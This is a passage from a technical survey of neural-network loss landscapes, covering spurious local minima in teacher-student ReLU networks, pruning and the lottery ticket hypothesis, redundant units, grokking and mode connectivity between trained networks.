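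The general proof starts from the best linear fit and chooses biases that keep every unit on for all the training data. It requires distinct inputs, a single output and data that no linear model fits perfectly, conditions that almost any dataset meets in practice. The activation can be any function made of two straight pieces with different slopes, as long as it increases for positive inputs and doesn't decrease for negative ones. Even a slight bend, such as slopes of 1 and 1.001, is enough to create spurious minima, which linear networks don't have.

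Smooth activations don't prevent bad local minima either. Yun and colleagues give a dataset of three points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), with targets 0, 0 and 1. A network with two sigmoid or tanh units can fit this dataset perfectly, but it also has a local minimum where it outputs ⅓ for every point.

In the example with |x|, the weights can leave the bad local minimum without the loss ever rising. They can move without changing the output until the first unit supplies the ⅔ on its own and the second has a readout of zero. The second unit's incoming weights then have no effect, so they can change until it computes ReLU(x). Raising its readout now lowers the loss. Yun and colleagues cite a proof by Luca Venturi, Afonso Bandeira and Joan Bruna that a network with at least as many hidden units as training examples has no spurious valleys, meaning that from any setting of the weights, some path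 leads to the lowest loss without ever going uphill. Exact gradient descent wouldn't follow the flat part of such a path, because the gradient there is zero, but the noise in SGD could move the weights along it.

The theorem also does not imply that training ends up in these minima. They occur where every unit is on for every example, whereas at a typical random start about half of the units are off for any given input. To find out how often training gets trapped, researchers had to train networks on problems whose best solution they knew.

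### Training a student on a known teacher

In the teacher-student setting, a student network learns to copy the outputs of a teacher network with known weights. If the student has at least as many units as the teacher, it can reach zero loss, and any minimum with a higher loss is spurious.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a setting close to the simplest nonlinear case. The teacher and student networks each sum ReLU units, with no biases and all readout weights fixed at 1. The teacher's weight vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the loss is the exact average over that distribution, so there is no finite training set to overfit.

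Several groups had hoped to prove that this problem has no spurious minima. Safran and Shamir showed that it does for teachers and students with 6 to 20 units. They could not solve for the critical points by hand, so they ran gradient descent until it stalled and then proved that a true minimum lay nearby. If the gradient has length at most ε, every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ, and B bounds the third derivatives, then moving a distance t in any direction changes the loss by at least

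−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

When ε is tiny, this is positive for a range of small distances t. The point is then surrounded by a sphere on which the loss is higher, so a local minimum must lie inside the sphere. For six units, the loss at the stalled point was 0.025, the smallest eigenvalue was about 0.0047, and the minimum lay within roughly 10⁻⁷ of the point. Safran and Shamir calculated these bounds with software that guarantees its precision, so rounding errors could not invalidate the proof.

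They then ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes. The share of runs that ended near a proven spurious minimum rose steeply with the size of the teacher:

| Units in the teacher | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra units, they found no spurious minima among students of up to 20 units. A little extra width helped, even though these students were far smaller than the convergence theorems require.

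### Splitting a unit in two

A construction that Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari analyzed in 2000 gives part of the reason. Suppose a small network is at a critical point, and one of its units contributes aσ(w·x) to the output. We can replace this unit with two duplicates that have the same incoming weights w and the readouts λa and (1 − λ)a. As with any duplicate group, the function and the loss stay the same for any λ.

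Let r be the network's output minus the target, and let the loss be half the average of r². Because the small network is at a critical point, the derivatives for the original unit are zero:

average of rσ(w·x) = 0 and a × average of rσ′(w·x)x = 0

In the larger network, the derivative with respect to each copy's readout is the first of these expressions. The derivative with respect to each copy's incoming weights is the second, multiplied by λ or by 1 − λ. All these derivatives are zero, so a critical point of the small network becomes a line of critical points in the larger one, parameterized by λ.

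Whether training can leave this line depends on what happens when the copies move apart. Shift the first copy's incoming weights by (1 − λ)u and the second's by −λu, where u is a small vector. The effects on the output cancel to first order, because λa(1 − λ) − (1 − λ)aλ = 0. The remaining effect comes from the curvature of the activation and changes the loss by about

½λ(1 − λ) × uᵀBu, with B = a × average of rσ″(w·x)xxᵀ

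The matrix B belongs to the small network, while λ(1 − λ) depends only on how the copies share the readout. It is positive if λ lies between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. For a unit with readout 6 at a strict local minimum of the small network, the possibilities are:

| λ | Readouts of the copies | λ(1 − λ) | If B has only positive eigenvalues | If B has only negative eigenvalues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
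| ⅓ | 2 and 4 | 2/9 | local minimum | saddle |
| 5/3 | 10 and −4 | −10/9 | saddle | local minimum |

If B has eigenvalues of both signs, the loss falls in some direction for every λ except 0 and 1. At those two values this term is zero, so whether the loss falls depends on higher-order terms. The small network cannot decrease its loss this way, because doing so requires two units to move in different directions and it has only one. With ReLU, σ″ is zero except at the kink, so only inputs at which the unit is just switching on or off contribute to B.

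Itay Safran, Gilad Yehudai and Ohad Shamir applied this idea to the teacher-student problem in 2021. As Huang and colleagues describe the result, when a student as wide as its teacher is at a spurious minimum, splitting one of its units gives the Hessian a negative eigenvalue, which turns the minimum into a saddle.

An extra unit also connects the good solutions to each other. Suppose units A and B, in the first two slots of a network, solve a task with zero loss, and a third slot has a readout of zero. The third slot's incoming weights can change to match A's, and A's readout can then move to that slot, all without changing the function. This frees the first slot, so B can move there in the same way, and A can then move from the third slot to the second. The network has gone from the order A, B to the order B, A with zero loss throughout.

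Berfin Şimşek and colleagues proved in 2021 that one extra unit per layer is enough to join all the reorderings of a zero-loss network into one connected set. They also counted the flat pieces that make up this set and the flat pieces of critical points that come from splitting units in networks too small for the task. The pieces from smaller networks outnumber the zero-loss pieces when there are only a few extra units, but the zero-loss pieces are more numerous when the extra units far outnumber those the task needs.

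### How the other units hold a trap in place

Huang and colleagues returned to Safran and Shamir's problem to find out what the traps look like and why some of them survive extra width. Their method tracks how the weight vectors relate to each other instead of following every weight. For input dimension d, student weights wᵢ and teacher weights w*ₘ, they define three sets of overlaps:

- Q, the overlaps between student units, wᵢ·wⱼ/d;
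- R, the overlaps between student and teacher units, wᵢ·w*ₘ/d;
- T, the overlaps between teacher units, which are fixed.

Each unit multiplies the input by its weights. When the inputs are Gaussian, the results are jointly Gaussian, and these overlaps give their covariances. The loss therefore depends on the weights only through Q, R and T. A student with 17 units and 784 inputs has 13,328 weights, but if the teacher also has 17 units, 442 overlaps determine the loss, whatever the input size. Under gradient descent, the overlaps follow their own equations, which Huang and colleagues solved numerically.

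The final losses clustered at a few separate levels. At each level, a certain number of student units were anti-aligned, pointing away from the teacher unit they should have matched. Huang and colleagues then assumed that all the anti-aligned units have the same overlaps as one another, and likewise all the aligned ones. For students as wide as the teacher, this leaves 11 equations, whose solutions reproduce the observed loss levels.

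The minimum that Safran and Shamir published for six units is the simplest case. One student unit has a component of −0.60 along the first teacher direction, where it should have 1, and 0.22 along each of the others. Each of the other five units has a component of 0.99 along its own teacher direction and 0.31 along the first. The six components along the first direction add up to 5 × 0.31 − 0.60, or about 0.94, close to the teacher's total of 1.

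An identity from Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, helps to explain why this arrangement is stable:

ReLU(z) = ½|z| + ½z

Reversing a unit's weights changes the sign of z, which leaves the |z| part unchanged and flips the linear part. An anti-aligned unit therefore gets the |z| part roughly right and only the linear part wrong, and the other five units correct for this by tilting their weights. If the anti-aligned unit began to shrink or turn around, it would spoil its match on |z| and the linear parts would add up to too much, so the loss would rise before it could fall. Huang and colleagues call this compensation. The more units are anti-aligned, the more the others have to compensate, until the arrangement is no longer stable.

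They ran 10,000 random starts for each of three student sizes, all with a teacher of 17 units:

| Anti-aligned units at the end | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra unit eliminated the traps with a single anti-aligned unit, and the equations no longer had a stable solution of that kind. Traps with two or more anti-aligned units survived, and those with four became slightly more common. The surviving traps are not just old ones with an idle unit added, because the extra unit takes part in the compensation. This is why analyzing what happens when a unit splits at an old minimum does not find them. (About 19% of the runs with 18 units are missing from the table, presumably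 because they ended with five or more anti-aligned units or hadn't settled.)

The exact percentages should be read with caution because they vary within the paper. In a separate comparison of training methods, plain gradient descent with 19 student units reached the global minimum in only 77.50% of 10,000 runs, and Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference from 99.63%. Slow convergence may explain the gap, since Safran and Shamir found no bad local minima with two extra units. With 18 units, the success rate ranges from 57.5% to 64.2% across the paper.

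Training the readouts as well made no difference for students of the same width as the teacher, and 13.24% of runs succeeded. Fixing the length of every student unit's weights prevented the extra units from shrinking to zero, so even the best runs with 19 student units ended with a loss of about 0.36.

A single extra unit also helps less as the teacher grows. With a teacher of 8 units, 99.74% of students with one extra unit succeeded, compared with 44.24% for a teacher of 19. Two extra units were almost always enough for a teacher of 17 units in the main experiment, but with a teacher of 20, some students of 22 units still got stuck at a high loss. Larger teachers may require more extra units.

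Compensation also depends on the activation function. Huang and colleagues found anti-aligned units with leaky ReLU, which has a slight slope for negative inputs. In a few runs with an S-shaped activation, they found local minima with no anti-aligned units.

### A trap at every width

Zimmermann and colleagues proved that extra units do not always remove spurious local minima. Their example is a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. For this teacher, students of every width from three units up have a spurious local minimum. The student's readouts can vary, and at these minima they are all positive.

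The reason is that, at the bad minimum of the three-unit student, the curvature that decides whether two copies can separate is positive for one of the units. If you split this unit into any number of copies with positive readouts, moving them apart raises the loss. So a student with 1,000 units can be stuck with 998 of them equivalent to a single unit. More generally, for two-input networks of this type, Zimmermann and colleagues show that at any critical point where all the student's readouts are positive, its units point in at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. With a three-unit teacher, that means at most six directions, however wide the student is.

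This doesn't contradict Chizat and Bach's theorem about infinitely wide networks. At the bad minimum, a new unit pointing in another direction would lower the loss, but all the student's units have bunched together elsewhere. A very wide network whose units start out covering every direction would already have one pointing close to the direction needed. The proof shows that the bad minimum exists at every width, but it doesn't estimate how often training ends there.

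Changing the architecture can remove bad local minima where extra width does not. Zimmermann and colleagues add a linear skip connection, which passes a learned weighted sum of the inputs straight to the output. Since ReLU(−z) + z = ReLU(z), the skip can correct a unit that points the wrong way, so the other units need not compensate for it. They prove that, with the skip, every local minimum with non-negative student readouts has zero loss. This result requires the student to have at least as many units as the teacher, and the teacher to have positive readouts and weight vectors that all lie in one plane. The team relied heavily on language models to find the proofs and checked them with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

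Safran and Shamir's perpendicular teachers with six or more units don't lie in a plane, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that it extends to all teachers with positive readouts.

### Deep networks, real data and finite training sets

The calculations of Safran and Shamir, Huang, and Zimmermann all use an exact formula for how the outputs of two ReLU units correlate when the inputs are Gaussian. The formula has no counterpart for deeper networks, as Zimmermann and colleagues note, so it is still an open question how skip connections, which route signals around layers, affect the minima of deep networks. Engineers find deep networks easier to train with skip connections, but this could be for reasons unrelated to minima.

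A minimum of the loss averaged over all possible inputs need not be a minimum of the loss on a finite training sample, and the loss on a sample can have minima that the average loss lacks. Zimmermann and colleagues extend their result to finite samples only for minima that are the lowest point within a ball of some fixed radius. The smaller the radius, the more closely the sample may have to resemble the Gaussian distribution. They leave open whether ordinary local minima with a positive loss can occur on finite samples.

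Yun and colleagues' theorem applies to real, finite datasets, but the local minima it constructs fit the training data only as well as linear regression. Any trained network that beats linear regression on its training data is not at one of these minima, though it could still be stuck at a spurious minimum with lower loss. The proof that there are no spurious valleys also covers real data, but it requires as many hidden units as training examples. Language models train on trillions of tokens, and none has a layer nearly that wide.

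The teacher-student results are also hard to apply because they measure extra width relative to the teacher. A task like predicting text has no teacher to compare against, and nobody knows the smallest network that could reach a given loss. A layer with 10,000 units might have thousands more than it needs or be too small for the task, and you can't tell which from its size alone.

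## From 2018: how much of a trained network can be removed, and why training builds duplicates

Without a teacher network to compare against, researchers estimate how much of a trained network is spare by pruning it, which means deleting parts and measuring how much worse it performs. Pruning dates from around 1990, but in 2018 it led researchers to ask why, if a network can keep its accuracy with a tenth of its weights, the other nine tenths are needed during training.

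### Deleting weights

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla worked out which weights a network can best do without. At a minimum of the loss the gradient is zero, so the main effect of setting a weight to zero comes from the curvature. If you ignore higher-order terms and interactions between weights, deleting a weight u raises the loss by about

½hu²

where h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of that weight. Le Cun and colleagues call this quantity the weight's saliency. A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 has a saliency of 0.5, and a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.05, so here the larger weight is the better one to delete.

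They tried this on a network that read handwritten zip codes and had 2,578 adjustable parameters. The formula predicted the rise in the loss well for about the first 800 deletions. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with almost no change in the loss on training or test images. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss clearly more than deleting those with the lowest saliency first.

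The saliency formula doesn't account for how the remaining weights can adjust after a deletion, which matters when units are duplicated. Suppose two copies of a unit have readouts a₁ and a₂ of ½ each, and the loss is (1 − a₁ − a₂)². Each readout has a curvature of 2 and a saliency of ¼, and deleting one raises the loss from 0 to ¼. But if the other readout can then grow to 1, the loss returns to zero, so the network needs only one of the copies. Babak Hassibi and David Stork built this kind of adjustment into their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, they criticize Le Cun's method for ignoring interactions between weights and warn that small weights can be necessary for a low error.

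A network can also be redundant within a single unit. When a unit's input is an image, its weights for neighboring pixels tend to be similar, so a few of them are enough to predict the rest. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) wrote a layer's weight matrix as a product UV. They fixed U in advance, using the expected smoothness of the weights or correlations in the data, and trained only V, which holds a small sample of each unit's weights. For a layer with 784 inputs and 500 units, training 40 weights per unit reduces the number of trained weights from 392,000 to 20,000.

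In their best case, Denil and colleagues could predict more than 95% of a network's weights without losing accuracy. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, learning only a quarter of the parameters barely reduced accuracy. But the choice of U mattered, and training both factors from scratch worked less well than training the full matrix. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) adds that the predictors depend on the task, so the result does not guarantee that one fixed U would work for other functions.

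In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) returned to the simpler method of deleting the smallest weights and applied it to large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs. They alternated between pruning and retraining.

| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Error before | Error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
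| AlexNet | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50% | 31.34% |

Pruning removed a larger share of the weights from some layers than from others. AlexNet's largest fully connected layer, with 38 million weights, kept only 9% of them, while the first convolutional layer kept 84%. Some of the deleted weights had contributed to the network's accuracy. Without retraining, AlexNet could lose half of its weights with no loss of accuracy, but its accuracy began to fall when only about a third of them were left. Beyond that point, retraining had to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones. Retraining the pruned AlexNet took 173 hours, more than twice as long as the original training.

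Han and colleagues also found that retraining a pruned network worked better from its remaining weights than from new random ones. This suggested that the smaller network could represent a good solution but could not easily learn it from scratch.

### The lottery ticket experiment

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether the small network could learn by itself after all, if it started from the right weights. Their procedure was:

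1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the smallest weights, typically 20% of those that remain.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the smaller network, and repeat from step 3 to shrink it further.

About 21% of the weights remain after seven rounds and 3.5% after fifteen. As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept the same connections but gave them new random weights.

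They first used a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST. The reset network with 21% of the weights reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the full network. Test accuracy was highest with 13.5% of the weights, at more than 0.3 percentage points above the full network's. It fell back to the full network's level with 3.6% of the weights. The control with 21% of the weights took 2.5 times as long as the reset network to reach its lowest held-out loss, and was half a percentage point less accurate.

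A subnetwork that starts from its original weights and matches the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps is a "winning ticket". The lottery ticket hypothesis states that randomly initialized dense networks contain such subnetworks. Three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed larger gains:

| Network | Greatest speedup over the full network | Greatest gain in test accuracy |
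| --- | --- | --- |
| Conv-2 | 3.5 times, with 8.8% of weights | 3.4 points, with 4.6% of weights |
| Conv-4 | 3.5 times, with 9.2% of weights | 3.5 points, with 11.1% of weights |
| Conv-6 | 2.5 times, with 15.1% of weights | 3.3 points, with 26.4% of weights |

Frankle and Carbin found that the winning weights moved further during training than the others, so they did not start out unusually close to their final values.

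Kaarel Hänni cited research on lottery tickets as evidence that training from a random start misses good weights. On MNIST, the lottery tickets differed from the controls mostly in how fast they learned and how well they classified new digits. All the networks with at least 5% of their weights, including the controls, eventually classified every training digit correctly. These controls were therefore not stuck at a bad fit to the training data, but their solutions generalized less well.

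### Resetting to an early checkpoint

The procedure worked less reliably on deeper networks. With VGG-19 and a 20-layer residual network, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate. They found some at a lower rate, or when they raised the rate gradually at the start of training. For the residual network, the best tickets at the lower rate reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 90.5% for the full network at the higher rate.

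*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) solved this by resetting the surviving weights to their values from shortly after the start of training, a step known as rewinding. On ImageNet, subnetworks then matched the full networks:

| Network | Checkpoint | Weights deleted without losing accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | pass 4 of 90 over the data | 70% |
| Inception-v3 | pass 6 of 171 | 70% |
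| SqueezeNet | pass 10 of 150 | 50% |

Resetting these networks to their initial weights did not work, and SqueezeNet's subnetworks could not learn at all when rewound to a point too early in training. Because the weights at the checkpoint are no longer random, *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) calls the subnetworks "matching" instead of "winning". The claim for large networks is weaker than the original hypothesis because the good subnetwork appears only after the full network has been trained for a while.

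Maene, Li and Moens (2021), in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, used a more stable training method that let them reset large networks all the way to their initial weights. Their tickets then trained to the same regions of the loss landscape as before. They concluded that the pruning procedure could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network. On this view, the pattern of deleted weights, or mask, contains information about a solution that dense training has already found, and the ticket partly retraces the path to it.

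A matching subnetwork needs both the right mask and the right checkpoint. *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2024) notes that deleting random weights and then rewinding does not produce matching subnetworks. Frankle's doctoral thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, likewise concludes that these subnetworks depend on a combination of structure and initialization.

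### When a fresh start works as well

By contrast, Zhuang Liu and colleagues found in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) that training a pruned network from new random weights worked at least as well as fine-tuning its inherited weights. This held for all the leading methods they tested that remove whole units or channels. They concluded that the pruned network's architecture matters more than its inherited weights, and that pruning can be used to search for good architectures. They also found that winning tickets had no advantage over random initial weights with the best learning rate.

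Permutation symmetry helps explain the result for whole units. If you delete 30 of a layer's 100 units and draw new random weights for the rest, it makes no difference which 30 you deleted, because only the layer's new width carries over. A mask over individual weights, however, can preserve a specific pattern of connections.

The importance of the starting weights also depends on how much of the network is removed. Frankle and Carbin confirmed that VGG-19 could lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well from a new random start. But they found winning tickets after removing as much as 98.5%, and at that size a random start gave much lower accuracy. A network may need favorable starting weights only when it is very sparse and has little spare capacity.

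Later comparisons gave conflicting results. In *VACL* (2019), pruned versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 trained from scratch came within 0.16 percentage points of the fine-tuned ones. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that newer methods that adapt the mask and the weights to each other during training beat random restarts. In *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023), fine-tuning generally did better than training from scratch, by a wide margin on ImageNet. The survey also cites evidence that training from scratch takes more steps, so a comparison with a fixed number of training steps may favor fine-tuning.

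Mohammed Adnan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a mask fails with new starting weights partly because the units no longer have the same roles. Suppose the mask keeps the connections that make unit 3 an edge detector. With another random seed, unit 7 may be the one developing into an edge detector, and the mask then deletes connections that the edge detector depends on. Adnan's team trained dense networks from both sets of starting weights, matched up their units and reordered the mask accordingly. The reordered mask worked better with the new starting weights than the original. So part of the apparent dependence on the starting weights comes from how training assigns roles to units. The method does not save any training, because it requires a second trained dense network.

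### Copies in wide layers

Pruning shows that a network can work without many of its weights, but not that it contains several copies of the same mechanism, because a deleted weight may have contributed very little. To find copies, researchers have to compare units.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) studies the last hidden layer of convolutional image classifiers. When this layer is wide enough, its units tend to form groups whose members carry the same information and differ only by independent noise. Unlike the exact duplicates defined earlier, these "clones" are not interchangeable on every input.

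He then picked random subsets of the layer's units and measured how well each subset classified images. Subsets could fit the training images without the rest of the layer if they were larger than the interpolation width, which is the smallest width at which a network can fit all the training images. On test images, the errors of these larger subsets decreased roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the subset's size, and were similar to those of complete networks of the same width.

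Averaging four units that carry the same signal with independent noise halves the noise, and halving it again takes sixteen units in total. Each additional duplicate therefore improves the result by less than the one before, which is why a random subset of a layer can do nearly as well as the whole layer.

Doimo found clones in wide networks only when the networks fit all their training images and had been regularized, meaning that training included a measure against overfitting, such as weight decay. The study covers only the last hidden layer of image classifiers, so it does not show how common clones are in other layers or other types of network.

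In 2023, Vedant Nanda and colleagues reported what they called diffuse redundancy in networks trained on one set of images and then reused for other tasks. According to *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025), a random sample of a layer's units is nearly as accurate on the new task as the whole layer. For example, a random 20% of the units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified CIFAR-10 images with an accuracy within 5% of the full layer's. But CIFAR-10 has only 10 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so some of the units left out may represent distinctions that the easier task does not need.

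### How copies arise

Two units can end up computing nearly the same thing because gradient descent can update them in the same or similar ways. With the squared loss used earlier for split units, the gradient for a unit's readout a is the average of rσ(w·x), and the gradient for its incoming weights w is the average of rσ′(w·x)x, multiplied by a. The error r is the same for every unit, so two units that start with the same w and a receive the same gradient at every step and remain identical. Units that start close together receive similar gradients. For example, if the weight vectors of two ReLU units point 10° apart and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, one unit is on while the other is off for only about 6% of inputs.

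Units that start further apart can also converge. When all the starting weights are very small, the network's output is close to zero, so each unit has little effect on the error used to update the others. Several units can then turn toward the same useful direction before any of them has grown large enough to reduce the error much. Hartmut Maennel, Olivier Bousquet and Sylvain Gelly showed in 2018 that the units of a ReLU network with small initial weights gather around a limited number of directions, which depend on the data.

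Once there are two copies, the loss does not favor removing one. In the earlier example with loss (1 − a₁ − a₂)², if the two readouts start at 0.1 and 0.2, they have the same gradient, so they grow by the same amount and stop at 0.45 and 0.55. Any other pair that adds up to 1 gives the same loss, so duplicated units create flat lines in the landscape. Both copies also survive if the incoming weights train too and each unit's incoming and readout weights start out equally large. The stronger copy then grows faster in absolute terms, but the contributions keep their ratio of 1 to 2 and end at ⅓ and ⅔.

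Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, but it doesn't favor a single ReLU unit over copies that split its contribution. A unit with incoming weights of length 2 and a readout of 2 contributes with a strength of 2 × 2 = 4 and has a penalty of 2² + 2² = 8. Two copies with incoming weights of length √2 and readouts of √2 each have a strength of 2 and a penalty of 4, so the total strength and penalty are the same. The penalty is higher if copies partly cancel each other. For example, strengths of 5 and −1 also add up to 4, but their minimum penalty is 12.

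This fits with Doimo's observation of clones in regularized networks. Some forms of regularization, such as dropout, even favor copies. Dropout switches off random units at each training step, which adds noise to the output. If only one unit carries a needed signal, the signal disappears whenever that unit is off. Splitting the signal equally between two copies halves the variance of this noise, and so halves the expected squared error it adds.

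Finally, both components of the gradient contain r, so they shrink as the network fits its training data. The gradient then does little to change any redundant structure that remains, including partly developed copies. Han and colleagues describe an extreme case in which pruning removes all of a unit's outgoing connections. The gradient for the unit's incoming weights is then zero, and only regularization can shrink them.

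### Grokking, where training does clean up

Weight decay can remove redundant structure if two mechanisms need different amounts of weight to produce the same output. The best-known example is grokking, which Alethea Power and colleagues described in 2022. They trained small transformers on arithmetic and similar tasks, using only some of the possible examples. The networks soon fit the training examples but did badly on the rest. After much more training, their accuracy on the unseen examples rose sharply.

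In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, with strong weight decay. The network learned a general method that represents numbers as sines and cosines of a few frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities.

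Nanda and colleagues could track this method during training by removing its frequencies from the output, or by removing everything else. They identified three phases:

| Passes over the training data | What changes in the network |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 1,400 | it memorizes the training examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | the general method develops alongside memorization |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | weight decay removes the memorizing weights |

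During the second phase, the network could answer the training examples both from memory and by a general method. Its sudden improvement on unseen examples came in the clean-up phase, when the general method was already largely in place and the memorizing weights stopped interfering with it.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained the outcome in terms of efficiency. Memorization needs more weight for each added example, while the general method needs the same amount for any number of examples. With enough examples, the general method produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay shifts the network toward it. They predicted that training on a small enough set would favor memorization, and found that a network could revert to memorizing after it had grokked if they continued its training on fewer examples.

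So a trained network can keep losing redundant structure long after it fits its data. But the removed mechanism was a less efficient alternative, not an equal copy, and removing it depended on strong weight decay and thousands of passes over a small dataset. Other researchers have since produced grokking without weight decay, so this explanation does not cover every case.

### Waste, or the price of a reliable search

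Yavuz and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix*, treat redundancy as wasted capacity. If two units are correlated, the second adds less information than it could. They developed an index that compares the correlations between units with those expected by chance. On small image datasets, networks with a low index usually had higher accuracy, and very wide layers could become highly redundant. This doesn't establish that redundancy lowered the accuracy, because a poor training setup could cause both high redundancy and low accuracy.

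Bi and colleagues argue instead that some redundancy is useful. They measure redundancy by how far a set of units is from statistical independence. For two normally distributed units with correlation c, one version of this measure is −½ log(1 − c²), which is 0.14 for a correlation of 0.5 and 1.96 for 0.99. In their experiments, networks that learned to fill in missing parts of images generalized best at an intermediate level of redundancy. They use these experiments to illustrate their theory, not to benchmark performance.

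Both findings can be true. A layer has lost information if all its units carry the same signal, but not if it holds several noisy copies of every signal it needs. Averaging those copies makes its output more reliable. An overall measure of correlation doesn't distinguish well between these cases.

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) gives another reason why redundancy might help. Suppose strings of 20 bits describe functions, and everything after an end marker is ignored. If a function's description takes 5 bits, including the marker, the other 15 bits can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings describe that function. Only 1,024 strings describe a function that takes 10 bits, so a random string is 32 times more likely to describe the simpler one. Spare units can have a similar effect, because a function that needs few units leaves the others free to vary. However, the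 argument is about choosing at random among all the networks that fit the data, which gradient descent does not do.

Redundancy may also be a by-product of what makes training succeed. Frankle and Carbin conjectured, without testing it, that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. Suppose a task needs a unit that detects a certain feature, and each unit has a 1% chance of starting close enough to learn it. In a layer of 10 units, the chance that at least one does is under 10%. With 500 units, the chance is over 99%, but an average of five units start close enough, so a layer wide enough to learn the feature reliably will usually learn it several times.

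The teacher-student experiments support the first half of this argument, since students with a few more units than their teacher got trapped far less often. The extra units help during training, and many of them can be removed afterwards. This also explains how a pruned network can be adequate for the task yet hard to train from scratch. But how much of a network can be removed is weak evidence of how much it could improve, because removing a duplicate unit shows only that the remaining units can do the same work.

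## From 2018: how early training fixes where a network ends up

On large networks, lottery tickets trained well from an early checkpoint but not from the initial weights, so something important seems to happen in between. To find out what, researchers needed a way to tell whether two trained networks had ended up in the same place. Very different weights can compute the same function, so researchers measured the loss along paths between the two networks instead of comparing their weights.

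### Curved paths between trained networks

Goodfellow's group had found barriers on the straight line between networks trained with different seeds. In 2018, two groups showed that a slightly longer path can usually avoid them.

The loss (1 − vw)² shows how this is possible. It is zero at (2, ½) and (½, 2), but 0.32 at (1.25, 1.25), halfway along the straight line between them. The loss never exceeds 0.016 on a path of two straight segments that meet at (1, 1), and it stays at zero on the curve vw = 1, which also joins the two points.

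Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, looked for paths with a single bend between two trained networks. They held the networks fixed and adjusted only the weights at the bend. At each step they picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, test error rose to 90%, the same as random guessing among ten classes. On the bent paths, training loss and test error stayed nearly constant.

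Different paths can connect the same two networks. The bends found by two searches between one pair of VGG-16 networks were 29.6 apart, while the networks were 50 apart. The networks along a path also do not all compute the same function. For a deep residual network, averaging the outputs of one endpoint and the network 40% of the way along the path gave as low an error as averaging the outputs of the two endpoints.

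Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from chemistry. They placed a chain of points between two networks and moved each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points could not all slide down to the ends. Where the loss between neighboring points was too high, they added more points. They did this for ten trained networks of each type. CIFAR-100 in the table is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

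| Network and dataset | Training loss at the ends | Highest training loss on the path | Test error at the ends | Highest test error on the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 21.4% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| DenseNet-40, CIFAR-10 | 0.0008 | 0.0046 | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 30.3% | 32.4% |

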